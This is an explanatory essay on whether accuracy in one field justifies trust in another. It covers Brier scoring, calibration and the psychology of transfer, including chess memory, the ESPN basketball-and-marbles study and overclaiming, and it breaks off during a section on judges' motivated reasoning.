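# Whether expertise in one field carries over to others, and how to judge a thinker on untestable claims

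## Expertise, accuracy and claims that cannot be checked

People tend to believe someone who has proved accurate about one subject when that person speaks on another. Whether they should is an old question, which belongs to both epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) and the psychology of judgement. In Plato's *Apology* (translated by Harold North Fowler in 1914), Socrates tells an Athenian court how he tested an oracle. The priestess at Delphi had declared that nobody was wiser than Socrates. He did not believe it, and looked for a counterexample among people with a reputation for wisdom. He found that the politicians only seemed wise, to many people and especially to themselves. The poets could explain their own poems less well than almost any bystander, and Socrates put their gift down to inspiration. The craftsmen did know things that he did not. But each of them, because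 he practised his art well, thought himself very wise in "the other most important matters" too, and Socrates thought this folly obscured the wisdom they had.

This is one man's account of his own interviews, written up by an admirer, so it is poor evidence about Athenian potters. It is useful because it isolates the inference that someone who is accurate on A is trustworthy on B. That inference needs another premise, that whatever made the person accurate on A also applies to B. Sometimes it does, and someone who is usually right about French elections probably has something useful to say about Belgian ones. But it is hard to see how a potter's feel for clay could help in deciding how to govern a city.

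The craftsmen's case has a further awkwardness. Socrates had no answer key for the most important matters, so how could he tell that they were wrong? Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, reads the passage as an early description of successful people passing judgement outside their competence, and points out that Socrates did not need to know the answers himself. He could draw out contradictions in what a man said. A man who contradicts himself is wrong somewhere. (A man who does not may still be wrong everywhere, which limits the method.)

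### Four terms

When people say that someone "knows what they're talking about", they don't distinguish between several different things. Domain expertise is having enough of a field's evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer its questions reliably. This definition follows Ballantyne's account of expertise as a combination of evidence and skills. Reliability is the tendency of a person's judgements on a given kind of question to be true or, when given as probabilities, to be well calibrated (explained below). General judgement is the ability to reach accurate conclusions across many subjects, including those outside one's expertise. A track record is the complete set of a person's past checkable judgements, with how each turned out. A person can have any one of these without the others.

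Seismologists have expertise in why earthquakes happen and where they are likely, but they cannot reliably predict when the next major one will strike. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, where a prediction has to give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. USGS scientists can only calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a certain area within a certain number of years. A seismologist may also have poor judgement about everything else, and may never have written down a forecast that can be checked.

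This is in some tension with the definition of expertise, which includes reliability. The best solution is to treat expertise as covering a field's questions taken together, and to accept that every field has open ones. Ballantyne goes further and counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of Newton's views were mistaken, because Newton had enough of the evidence then available and the skill to weigh it.

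A person can easily be reliable on a subject without being an expert in it. Someone who copies eclipse times from an almanac can be right about eclipses for life without knowing how to calculate them or having good judgment about anything else. Laypeople get many of their true beliefs this way, by trusting experts.

The best-known example of general judgement is Bill Flack, a retired US Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska, whom Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting*, their book about forecasting contests. Flack has answered roughly three hundred questions about world affairs, often starting with no idea of the answer. He is not an expert on Shanghai, for instance, and may have to find out what the Shanghai Free Trade Zone is before he gathers facts, weighs the arguments and settles on an answer. Independent observers dated and scored every answer and found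 his accuracy excellent. He presumably had most of his ability before he signed up, when he had no record at all. There are surely kinds of question on which even he does no better than chance, since Tetlock and Gardner say that forecasters like him can see up to a year and a half ahead, not decades.

A good track record can come from luck alone. In 2008 and 2010 Paul, an octopus in an aquarium in Oberhausen, Germany, picked the winners of 12 football matches out of 14 by choosing between boxes of food marked with the teams' flags. Someone tossing a coin for each match would do at least that well about once in 155 attempts. Other animals made predictions too. Those at Chemnitz Zoo got all of Germany's group matches wrong in 2010 and did not become famous. A person who chose by the same method as Paul could have had the same record.

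The opposite case is more common among public commentators. Tetlock and Gardner compare Flack with Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist who became known for his reporting from Lebanon. Friedman knows the Middle East well, but when they wrote, nobody had rigorously tested how accurate his forecasts were. So his admirers brought up the Arab Spring, his critics brought up Iraq, and neither side had much evidence.

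### Four ways to be untestable

An untestable claim is one that nobody can now check against an outcome. A claim can be untestable for four reasons, which need different remedies.

Some claims cannot be checked yet because the outcome is a long way off. Tetlock and Gardner observe that banks pay famous pundits to tell wealthy clients about the global economy in 2050, and nobody can check those forecasts until then. A good record on nearer questions is weaker support than it looks. Tetlock collected experts' forecasts on politics and economics from 1984 to 2004, and found that the experts beat chance most easily on questions one year out and were close to chance by three to five years. Some distant predictions can still be trusted. Astronomers can give the time of sunrise in Kansas City fifty years from now, and it is reasonable to believe them today because the same laws have given the right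 time on every morning so far. No laws with such a record support forecasts of the economy in 2050. The usual remedy is to look for proxy questions, which will be settled soon and whose answers bear on the distant one.

A forecast can also be hard to check because the event happens at most once. On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after the police took his scales and cart. Four weeks later the country's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, had fled. Suppose that at the start of that December a forecaster had given Ben Ali a 5% chance of losing power within two months. The forecast could have been sound even though he fell, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and nobody can rerun that winter twenty times to count. The 5% may even have been too high, since Tetlock and Gardner point out that an observer could have called the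 country a powder keg, on the same grounds, for decades. Waiting does not help, because the outcome is already known, but a forecaster can be judged on many one-off events together. For example, the tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015 posed nearly five hundred questions.

Vague wording is the easiest of the four to avoid. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance of success", and he took the odds to be favourable. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that they had expected readers to understand "not too good".

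Vague words can also hide disagreement among the people who wrote them. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who describes the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability*, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. The problem extends beyond intelligence work and the 1950s. Tetlock's 2016 slides, *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?*, put the range for "distinct possibility" at 21% to 84%, and for "it could happen" at 2% to 56%.

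Forecasts are easier to check when they give a numerical probability and a deadline. Kent tried a compromise, a chart that matched phrases to odds ("probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12). He met steady resistance from colleagues he called the poets, who thought the precision was bogus. They were right that some evidence doesn't support a number, and Kent himself wanted to keep the word "possible", without odds, for such cases. But someone still has to settle the wording before the event. Otherwise a forecaster can claim success for any outcome that remotely fits, as USGS says self-declared earthquake predictors do.

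Last, there may be no agreed way of settling a question, as with "Are we free?" and "Is there a God?" Ballantyne uses both to illustrate how several fields can come to share a question. On free will, neuroscientists look for unconscious precursors of our choices, experimental philosophers study what sways people's verdicts on thought experiments, and ethicists ask what blame requires. No authority will ever announce the answer. More precise wording helps a little, but the parties also disagree about what would count as an answer. We can only check a person's judgements against one another, as Socrates did, or against those of other capable people, and some scoring rules need no outcome.

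Many claims are untestable in several ways at once. "The next century will belong to Asia" is vague, and it predicts a one-off outcome far in the future. The vague wording needs fixing first, because nobody can choose a good proxy question for a claim until its author has said what would make it false.

### Scoring a forecast

Where there is an outcome, the arithmetic is short. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take the gap and square it. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all of a person's forecasts:

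$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

The attack on Yugoslavia never came. By this measure, the board member who had 20% in mind would have scored 0.04, Kent at 65% would have scored 0.42, and the board member at 80% 0.64, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

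Why square the gap? The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from playing the system, that is, from announcing something other than what they thought in order to score better. Suppose a forecaster really believes that rain has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and says *p* expects to score

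$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So honesty is the best policy, by the forecaster's own lights. It would not be if the score were the plain gap without the square. The forecaster who believes 70% would then expect 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, which is why Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a short tutorial, warns against that version.

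(A warning for anyone comparing published figures. Brier's original formula adds up the squares for "rain" and for "no rain", so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and its numbers are exactly double those here. The Good Judgment Project, the team in the IARPA tournament for which Flack forecast, also reported doubled scores. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time gets 0.32 on that scale, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* works out, and 0.16 on this one.)

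### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is not all one could want from a forecaster. Suppose two people forecast rain over the same 200 days, and it rains on 60 of them. The base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen, is 30%.

| | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
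|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% on all 200 days | rain on 60 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 days | rain on 45 of the 50 and on 15 of the 150 | 0.09 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. It rains 30% of the time when Ann says 30%, and 90% of the time when Ben says 90%. But Ann's forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella, because she gives the same probability every day. Ben also has discrimination, which means he gives higher probabilities to the days when it does rain.

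Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts, during which it rained three times. On his doubled scale the actual forecasts scored 0.19, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Someone who relied on a climate record of one wet period in five, and so said 20% every time, would have scored 0.44. So knowing which days will be wet improves the score much more than noticing that a spell is wetter than usual.

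In Kolassa's version, the score equals the calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. (Statisticians call the calibration error "reliability", although lower is better and the term does not mean reliability as defined above. They call discrimination "resolution".) The uncertainty term is the base rate times one minus the base rate. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both Ann and Ben, because they faced the same weather. Both have a calibration error of zero. Ann's discrimination is zero, so she scores 0.21. Ben's is 0.12, so he scores 0.09. Real forecasters' results are less tidy. Kolassa's worked example has 64 forecasts with a calibration error of 0.012, discrimination of 0.061 and uncertainty of 0.249, for a score of 0.199.

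The uncertainty term does not depend on the forecaster, so a raw score is unreliable evidence of expertise. Suppose Ann moves to a desert where it rains on 5% of days, and forecasts a 5% chance of rain every morning. She will score about 0.048, roughly half Ben's score, though she has learned only how rare rain is there. Anyone who wants to use a person's accuracy on A as a reason to trust them on B therefore needs to know what somebody with no insight into A would have scored on the same questions.

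## Why skill learned in one field tends to stay there

Suppose that Ben, who is good at forecasting rain, starts to forecast elections. His skill will help him if he learned to start from how often something happens and adjust from there, but not if he learned what the sky looks like on the evening before rain. Psychologists call applying a skill learned on one kind of task to a different kind "transfer", and they have argued for more than a century about how much of it there is.

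### Rectangles and darts

Around 1900, most writers on education believed that school subjects train general powers. They thought Latin strengthened reasoning and mathematics strengthened attention, and that pupils could then apply these powers to anything. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained people on a narrow task and measured them on similar tasks before and after. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. In another, they guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess.

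In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, practice made people much better at judging the areas of the rectangles they had trained on. All but one of them improved less on other shapes, and some didn't improve at all. Even among the rectangles, accuracy varied between nearly identical sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. That gap could be luck, since it rests on only ten guesses at each size, but in four of the six series Thorndike and Woodworth checked, there were far more such gaps than chance should produce.

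Their explanation was that practice on one task helps with another only so far as the two share parts, or "identical elements". Practice at addition helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. The exception among their subjects, whom they call Be., fits this fairly well. Be. had noticed a habit of guessing too low and got used to allowing for it. That correction didn't depend on the shape being a rectangle, so it worked on other shapes too.

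Charles Judd, another American psychologist, thought they had underrated general ideas. In 1908 he described an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target is not where it seems to be. Some of the boys first had a lesson on this effect, called refraction, and the others only practised. The two groups did about equally well at twelve inches. When the water was only four inches deep, the boys who had only practised were confused and kept missing, while the boys who knew the theory soon adjusted.

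Judd's result is appealing, but he didn't report how many boys took part or what they scored. In 1941 two other researchers tried something similar with ninety boys, using an air gun because darts bounced off the water. One group had no lesson, one read an explanation of refraction, and one read the same explanation plus a sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further.

| | Shots needed at 6 inches | Shots then needed at 2 inches |
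|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Explanation | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Explanation with the added sentence | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Explaining the theory helped, and a fuller explanation helped more, although only the difference between no explanation and the fullest one at two inches is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. Each group needed about three fewer shots at the second depth than at the first, and the explanation saved about 1.4 shots at either depth. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the principle helps people hit underwater targets, but not that it helps them especially when the depth changes. The evidence for that second claim, which was Judd's, still comes mostly from his own work.

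Research on transfer is hard to interpret partly because "a different task" can mean many things. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of research had settled little because people were comparing "apples and oranges", and they sorted the differences into nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner carries over: how general the skill is, what kind of improvement the researcher looks for (such as speed or accuracy), and whether the learner has to notice unprompted that the skill applies. The other six concern the context: subject, place, time elapsed, purpose, whether people work alone or together, and medium.

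*Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, describes a student who learns some genetics in the autumn and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The subject is the same and little time has passed, but the student is at a family gathering instead of in a classroom, and has to use the knowledge in conversation instead of on an exam. A student who does well on the exam could easily fail here, and one who succeeds here might still fail in a chemistry course. Barnett and Ceci concluded that it makes no sense to look for a single number for how well skills transfer to very different situations. They thought there was substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but that nobody had tested many of the conditions that matter most.

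### What a chess master knows

The best-known explanation of why skill is so narrow comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. He also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The players looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the same pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

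So the master did not have an exceptional memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that everybody can hold only a handful of items in mind for a few seconds, but a master's items are bigger. If the master sees a familiar cluster of four or five pieces as one item, five such clusters cover most of the board. This master also complained that some positions looked "unreasonable", as one would expect from someone who remembers by recognising. Three players is a tiny sample, but the result agrees with de Groot's, and later experiments have changed it only a little. They found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because these occasionally contain a familiar cluster.

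On one view, expertise is mostly a large stock of patterns and matching responses, so there is no reason to expect a chess player's patterns to help with anything else. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, list little transfer to other fields among the main findings of research on experts. An expert's skill can even depend on how a problem is presented. They describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees did better if they first read a list of the features visible in the picture. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, although it was accurate, apparently because it interfered with their usual way of looking.

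If chess skill consists of knowing chess patterns, then teaching children chess should not do much for their arithmetic. Chess masters are more intelligent than average, but that could easily be because intelligent people take to chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* pools studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises. It finds small to moderate gains in thinking skills and school results, with smaller gains in better experiments. A more recent review, *Cognitive Training*, puts the overall effect on distant tasks at zero. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes the matter as still "hotly debated", though both sides agree that training helps with tasks much like the ones people practised. None of these studies followed a mature expert into a new field, so they are only indirect evidence about whether expertise carries over.

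### Basketball experts and jars of marbles

A more direct test is to give people with a proven skill the same problem in a different form. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) did this with writers, commentators, analysts and executives at the American sports network ESPN.

A playoff series in the National Basketball Association (NBA) goes to the first team to win four games, so it lasts at most seven. From 2013 to 2015, an ESPN editor asked a panel of experts for the chance that a given team would win each of the seven games, if that game was played. From 2014, the editor also asked for the chance that the team would win the series. If the games are independent, the chances for each game determine the chance for the series. For example, an expert who gives a team a 65% chance in each of its four home games and 45% in each of its three away games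 should give it a 64.1% chance of winning the series. If the expert says 60%, the two answers differ by 4.1 points.

For the 165 experts who took part, the median gap between the series probability they stated and the one their game forecasts implied was 5 percentage points. The median gap was 10 points for 357 readers of an ESPN basketball blog, who answered the same questions about two series. The experts also did better than simple rules of thumb, such as giving the series the same probability as the first game.

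This is a test of coherence, meaning the agreement of a person's judgements with one another and with the rules of logic and probability. It is a different thing from accuracy. On the two series that both groups forecast, the experts' Brier score for single games was 0.318 and the readers' 0.341. Both are worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. (Underdogs won both series, so this says little about how good the experts were in an ordinary year.)

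Six months after the 2015 playoffs, the same editor invited 119 of the experts to do another task, and 44 did at least some of it. They saw seven jars, each with 100 marbles, some black and some red, and estimated the chance of getting at least four black marbles if one were drawn from each jar. In up to four of the five problems, the numbers of black marbles came from the expert's own playoff forecasts. If an expert had given a team a 65% chance of winning the first game, the first jar held 65 black marbles. The calculation was the same as for the team's chance of winning the series, because although a real series stops at the fourth win, playing all seven games would not change the winner.

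On these matched problems, the experts' average error was 6.6 points on the basketball versions and 13.5 on the marble versions. They spent nearly two minutes on a typical page, but would have done better on the marble versions by repeating the proportion of black marbles in the first jar. Experts who did well on one version did not do much better than average on the other. Across the 31 experts who did all four matched problems, the correlation between their average errors on the two versions was 0.08, where 1 would mean that one error predicts the other perfectly and 0 that it does not help predict it. Across single answers, the correlation was 0.19. The 0.08 is imprecise, because with 31 people the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.

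The last problem was the same for everyone. Each of the seven jars held 95 black marbles and 5 red ones. To get fewer than four blacks, one would have to draw at least four reds. There are 35 ways to choose which four jars give the reds, and each has a probability of 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or about 0.0000054, which makes 0.00019 in all. Five or more reds add almost nothing. So the chance of at least four blacks is

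$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.95^{k}\,0.05^{7-k} > 0.9998$$

Yet 60% of the experts answered 95%. That allows for failure one time in twenty, when the right figure is about one in 5,000. Only 27% said 99% or 100%. In the playoffs, four ballots had given a team 95% in every game, and all four put the series at 99% or 100%. (The ballot did not allow anything above 95% for a single game, so those experts may have had higher figures in mind.)

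Green and colleagues consider several explanations for the drop. The experts had produced the basketball probabilities themselves but only read the marble ones, and producing probabilities may help people keep their answers consistent. The marble draws are also independent, whereas some experts may think that a team that wins the first game is more likely to win the next. But nearly 80% of their series forecasts were within 10 points of the figure that independence implies, so they probably didn't believe this strongly. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because the quicker half did about as well as the slower half. The most important limitation is that the study tested only one change of setting and one kind of problem. Green and colleagues expect that pattern-matching skills might carry over to a new setting better than skill at keeping probabilities consistent.

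The ESPN experts also showed some sign of transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth had allowed that practice on one task might help people learn a new task faster, even if it left them no better at it to begin with, but they did not test this. The experts' average error on the marbles fell from 15 points in the first two matched problems to 11 in the next two. Each problem also asked which jar the fourth marble of one colour would most likely come from, the equivalent of asking how long a basketball series will last. Experts got this right 35% of the time at first and 56% later, which was as good as their basketball answers. Green and colleagues then paid people recruited online to do the same problems, setting the pay so that these people started at the experts' level. They did not improve on the fourth-marble question. On the other question, the difference between the two groups' improvement was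 small enough to be due to chance. Knowing basketball may therefore have helped the experts learn about marbles, though the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

### Bidders, footballers and grandmasters

Other researchers have invited professionals to play laboratory games that seem to need their skill. Green and colleagues review three sets of these studies, and the results are mixed.

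Construction firms bid for contracts without knowing exactly what the work will cost. The lowest bidder wins, and is likely to be the firm that underestimated the cost most, a trap economists call the winner's curse. Experienced bidders should know to leave a margin, but in a 1989 experiment, construction executives fell into the trap as often as undergraduates did. This may not show a failure of transfer, because interviews with executives suggested that they do not avoid the curse at work either. They can often amend or cancel a bid that turns out too low. Sports card dealers, however, did bid more cautiously in a laboratory auction than other people at the same card show.

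In football, a penalty taker who always shoots left will soon meet goalkeepers who dive left, so both should mix their choices unpredictably, in the right proportions. Professionals seem to do this on the pitch. One team of researchers had professionals play a card game with the same logic and found that they mixed well, but an economist who reanalysed the data concluded that they did not. In a separate experiment, professionals did no better than anyone else and did not see what the cards had to do with football. It isn't certain that they have the skill even on the pitch, because the tests on penalty kicks are too weak to detect moderate departures from perfect mixing.

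Chess players have to reason backwards from where a line of play will end. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to stop and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let it grow. Reasoning backwards from the last turn, each player should stop one turn before the other would, so the first player should stop at once. All 26 grandmasters in one study stopped at once, but all 16 in another passed. Those who passed may still have understood the game, because both players end up much richer if they keep passing.

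These studies settle little about whether skill transfers. Nobody had first shown that the builders and footballers had the skill in their own fields, and the game used to test the grandmasters may not measure theirs. The ESPN study is better evidence because Green and colleagues measured the skill first and then changed only the setting, but it is a single study of 44 volunteers.

### Which fields produce skill in the first place

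Decades of experience don't guarantee that a person has a skill to transfer. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who usually think of one course of action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if it seems to work, which it mostly does. Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt certain that he could tell how each would turn out, even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

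Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, proposed two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular patterns, so that the signs an expert can see are reliably connected with what happens. The expert must also have learned those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the expert feels is not a reliable guide.

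If expertise is a stock of patterns, it makes sense that acquiring it takes both a field that has patterns and feedback. People can't learn patterns that don't exist, and without feedback they can't tell real patterns from imaginary ones. The patterns don't have to be perfect. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good moves still win more often than bad ones, and players see the results quickly.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and listed the signs they had used, some of which were new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had learned to spot infection on an adult ward would have misread them.

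Applying the two conditions to other fields gives something like this:

| Judgement | Regular patterns? | Prompt, clear feedback? | Intuitive skill to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Yes | Yes | High |
| Spotting infection in newborns | Yes | Yes, from blood tests | High |
| Picking stocks | Few that prices do not already reflect | Yes | Little or none |
| Forecasting politics five years ahead | Weak | No, it takes five years | Little |
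| Predicting the date of a major earthquake | None known | Rarely | None |

The entry for stocks follows the argument in the online chapter *Expertise*. If a public sign showed that a share was about to rise, people would buy it and the price would rise at once, so the next person could learn nothing from the sign. The entry for politics agrees with what Tetlock found when he scored experts' forecasts. Long-range forecasters also get few chances to practice. Larrick and Feiler estimate that real expertise takes thousands of hours of practice, and someone who makes five-year forecasts, waiting for each result before trying again, will complete eight rounds in a forty-year career.

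Many fields have only weak patterns, and in these, simple formulas often predict better than people do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between statistical predictions and human ones, mostly by clinical psychologists, on matters such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas did better in almost every comparison, despite using less information. In a later study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and the researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because clinicians, unlike formulas, do not always give the same answer to the same case.

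The two conditions apply to intuition and do not rule out knowledge that people reach by explicit reasoning. An astronomer can correctly predict a sunrise fifty years away without having practised predictions that far ahead. But nobody gets feedback on untestable claims, so nobody can develop a trustworthy intuition for them by making a lot of them. If a thinker is good at judging such claims, the ability must come from explicit reasoning or from practice on something else.

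### When skill does travel

To use old knowledge on a new problem, people have to recognise that it is relevant, then recall it, then apply it. Many failures happen at the first step. *Transfer* describes one study in which students who had practised recalling what they had read about bats' wings could use it to answer questions about aircraft wings. In another, practice on one idea from a textbook chapter on evolution did not help with a different idea from the same section. The two kinds of wing have enough in common for knowledge of one to help with the other, but knowing about the fossil record doesn't tell a student the answer to a question about the genetic differences between species.

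Whether skill carries over depends on whether two problems share an underlying structure and whether the person can see it. Physicists sort physics problems by the principle that solves them, while beginners sort them by what is in the picture, such as an inclined plane. In a series of experiments in 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested ways to help people see the structure. Giving people several examples that looked different on the surface helped them carry a solution from one problem to another. Stating the principle, having people summarise it, or drawing a diagram did not help.

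This seems to contradict Judd, but his boys had an easier job. They had heard about refraction and were standing in front of a tank of water, so they did not have to work out that refraction was relevant. Gick and Holyoak's subjects had to find the relevant idea themselves. Explicit principles probably help most when someone else points out that they apply, and varied cases help people to notice for themselves. Mixed practice may work for a similar reason. Pupils who do addition, multiplication and division problems in a jumbled order have to decide which method each problem needs, unlike pupils who do twenty of the same kind in a row.

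Someone who defends an opinion outside their field by saying "my skills transfer" should be able to say which skill, and what the two problems have in common. Probability theory is a good candidate for a skill that transfers. The calculation for drawing marbles also gives the chance that a presidential candidate carries enough states to win, but only if the results in different states are independent. They are not, since a candidate who does badly in Ohio has probably done badly in Michigan. Knowing the rule explicitly lets a person see where it stops working, which a feel for basketball series does not.

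People can know the rule and still not apply it. Many of the ESPN experts had some statistical training, but most of them gave 95% for the last row of jars. Two of the 44 treated the task as a calculation. One sent the editor a spreadsheet. The other appears to have run a simulation, took more than twenty minutes, and got every answer right to the nearest percentage point.

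## Why accurate people and communities go wrong on other questions

The basketball experts who did badly on the marble problems had only lost an advantage. If that were all that happened to experts outside their fields, they would do about as well there as any other intelligent adult. But Arthur Conan Doyle, the physician who created Sherlock Holmes, published a book arguing that two young cousins had photographed real fairies. Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues note in *Nobelists Gone Wild* (2021) that many experts doubted the photographs at the time, and that the fairies were cardboard cut-outs. A lack of specialist knowledge does not explain Doyle's mistake. Several things could lead an able person into such an error, and each should produce a different pattern of mistakes.

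### Feeling like an expert

People are poor judges of where their own knowledge stops. In 2015 the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning published *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, a set of experiments on "overclaiming", or claiming to know things that do not exist. In one, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as inflation and home equity, but the researchers had made up "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the fake terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

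Some of them could have been showing off. But when the researchers warned 49 people that some terms on a list would be fictitious, those who thought themselves expert still claimed more familiarity with inventions such as "meta-toxins". The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* also describes an experiment that tested whether feeling expert causes the claims. Some people took an easy quiz on famous American cities, some took a very hard one on obscure places, and some took none. The easy quiz made people feel that they knew more geography, and they were then more likely than the others to recognise places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. (There is a real Cashmere in Washington state, but that could have misled all three groups equally.)

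These experiments measured or changed how expert people felt, so they don't show that real experts claim impossible knowledge. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning pooled 17 studies and reported that true experts overclaim less. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, describes the protection as modest.

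People with a little training may be the most at risk. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) describes how Atir and Dunning tested students before and after introductory courses. After a semester of finance, students claimed 56% more knowledge of made-up financial terms, such as "annualized credit", than before, while students in a course on another subject claimed 8% more. Psychology students were still overclaiming at a raised level two years later, and a single short lesson on GPS produced the effect among people recruited online. Atir suggests that students start to see themselves as experts and have learned just enough of a framework to guess what an unfamiliar term must mean.

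Specialists have a related problem with things they used to know. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people how well they could explain various topics, then had them write the explanations. Better-educated people judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but they overestimated themselves on topics from their own college subject and were surprised when they tried to explain them. Fisher and Keil's explanation is that people remember having understood a topic but don't notice how much detail they have forgotten.

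If overclaiming is the main cause of experts' errors, the errors should cluster near the expert's own field, where the vocabulary sounds familiar. Atir and colleagues found that people who felt expert in one subject, such as biology, overclaimed specifically in that subject. A heart surgeon should therefore be more prone to overclaim about nutrition than about the Ottoman Empire. Overclaiming might also explain why a surgeon has an opinion on taxes, but it gives no reason to expect errors to lean in a particular direction, such as toward the views of the surgeon's friends.

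### Taking sides

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has long studied how people protect their standing in a group by believing what the group believes. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether professional training prevents this. They recruited 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone decided two legal cases, rated a list of risks, and then answered four questions about their values, which placed them on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (favouring clear ranks and roles) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (people should look after one another).

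In the first case, a law forbade leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert preserve on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the United States illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who had left it for themselves while building a fence to keep such people out. Whether a container is debris does not depend on who left it. Yet 77% of hierarchical individualists in the public found that the aid workers had broken the law, and 41% found that the construction workers had. Egalitarian communitarians showed the opposite pattern, with 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the construction workers.

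In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, telling it that a job applicant was hiding links to the other side of the abortion debate. The law punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks, and participants had to decide whether the officer had a defence because he or she had not known that the ban existed. Half the participants read that the centre provided information on abortion, and the other half that it was a religious centre offering alternatives to abortion. The public split again, though less sharply. When the officer had helped the religious centre, 60% of egalitarian individualists found a violation, compared with 39% of hierarchical communitarians. When the officer had helped the centre that provided information on abortion, the two groups hardly differed.

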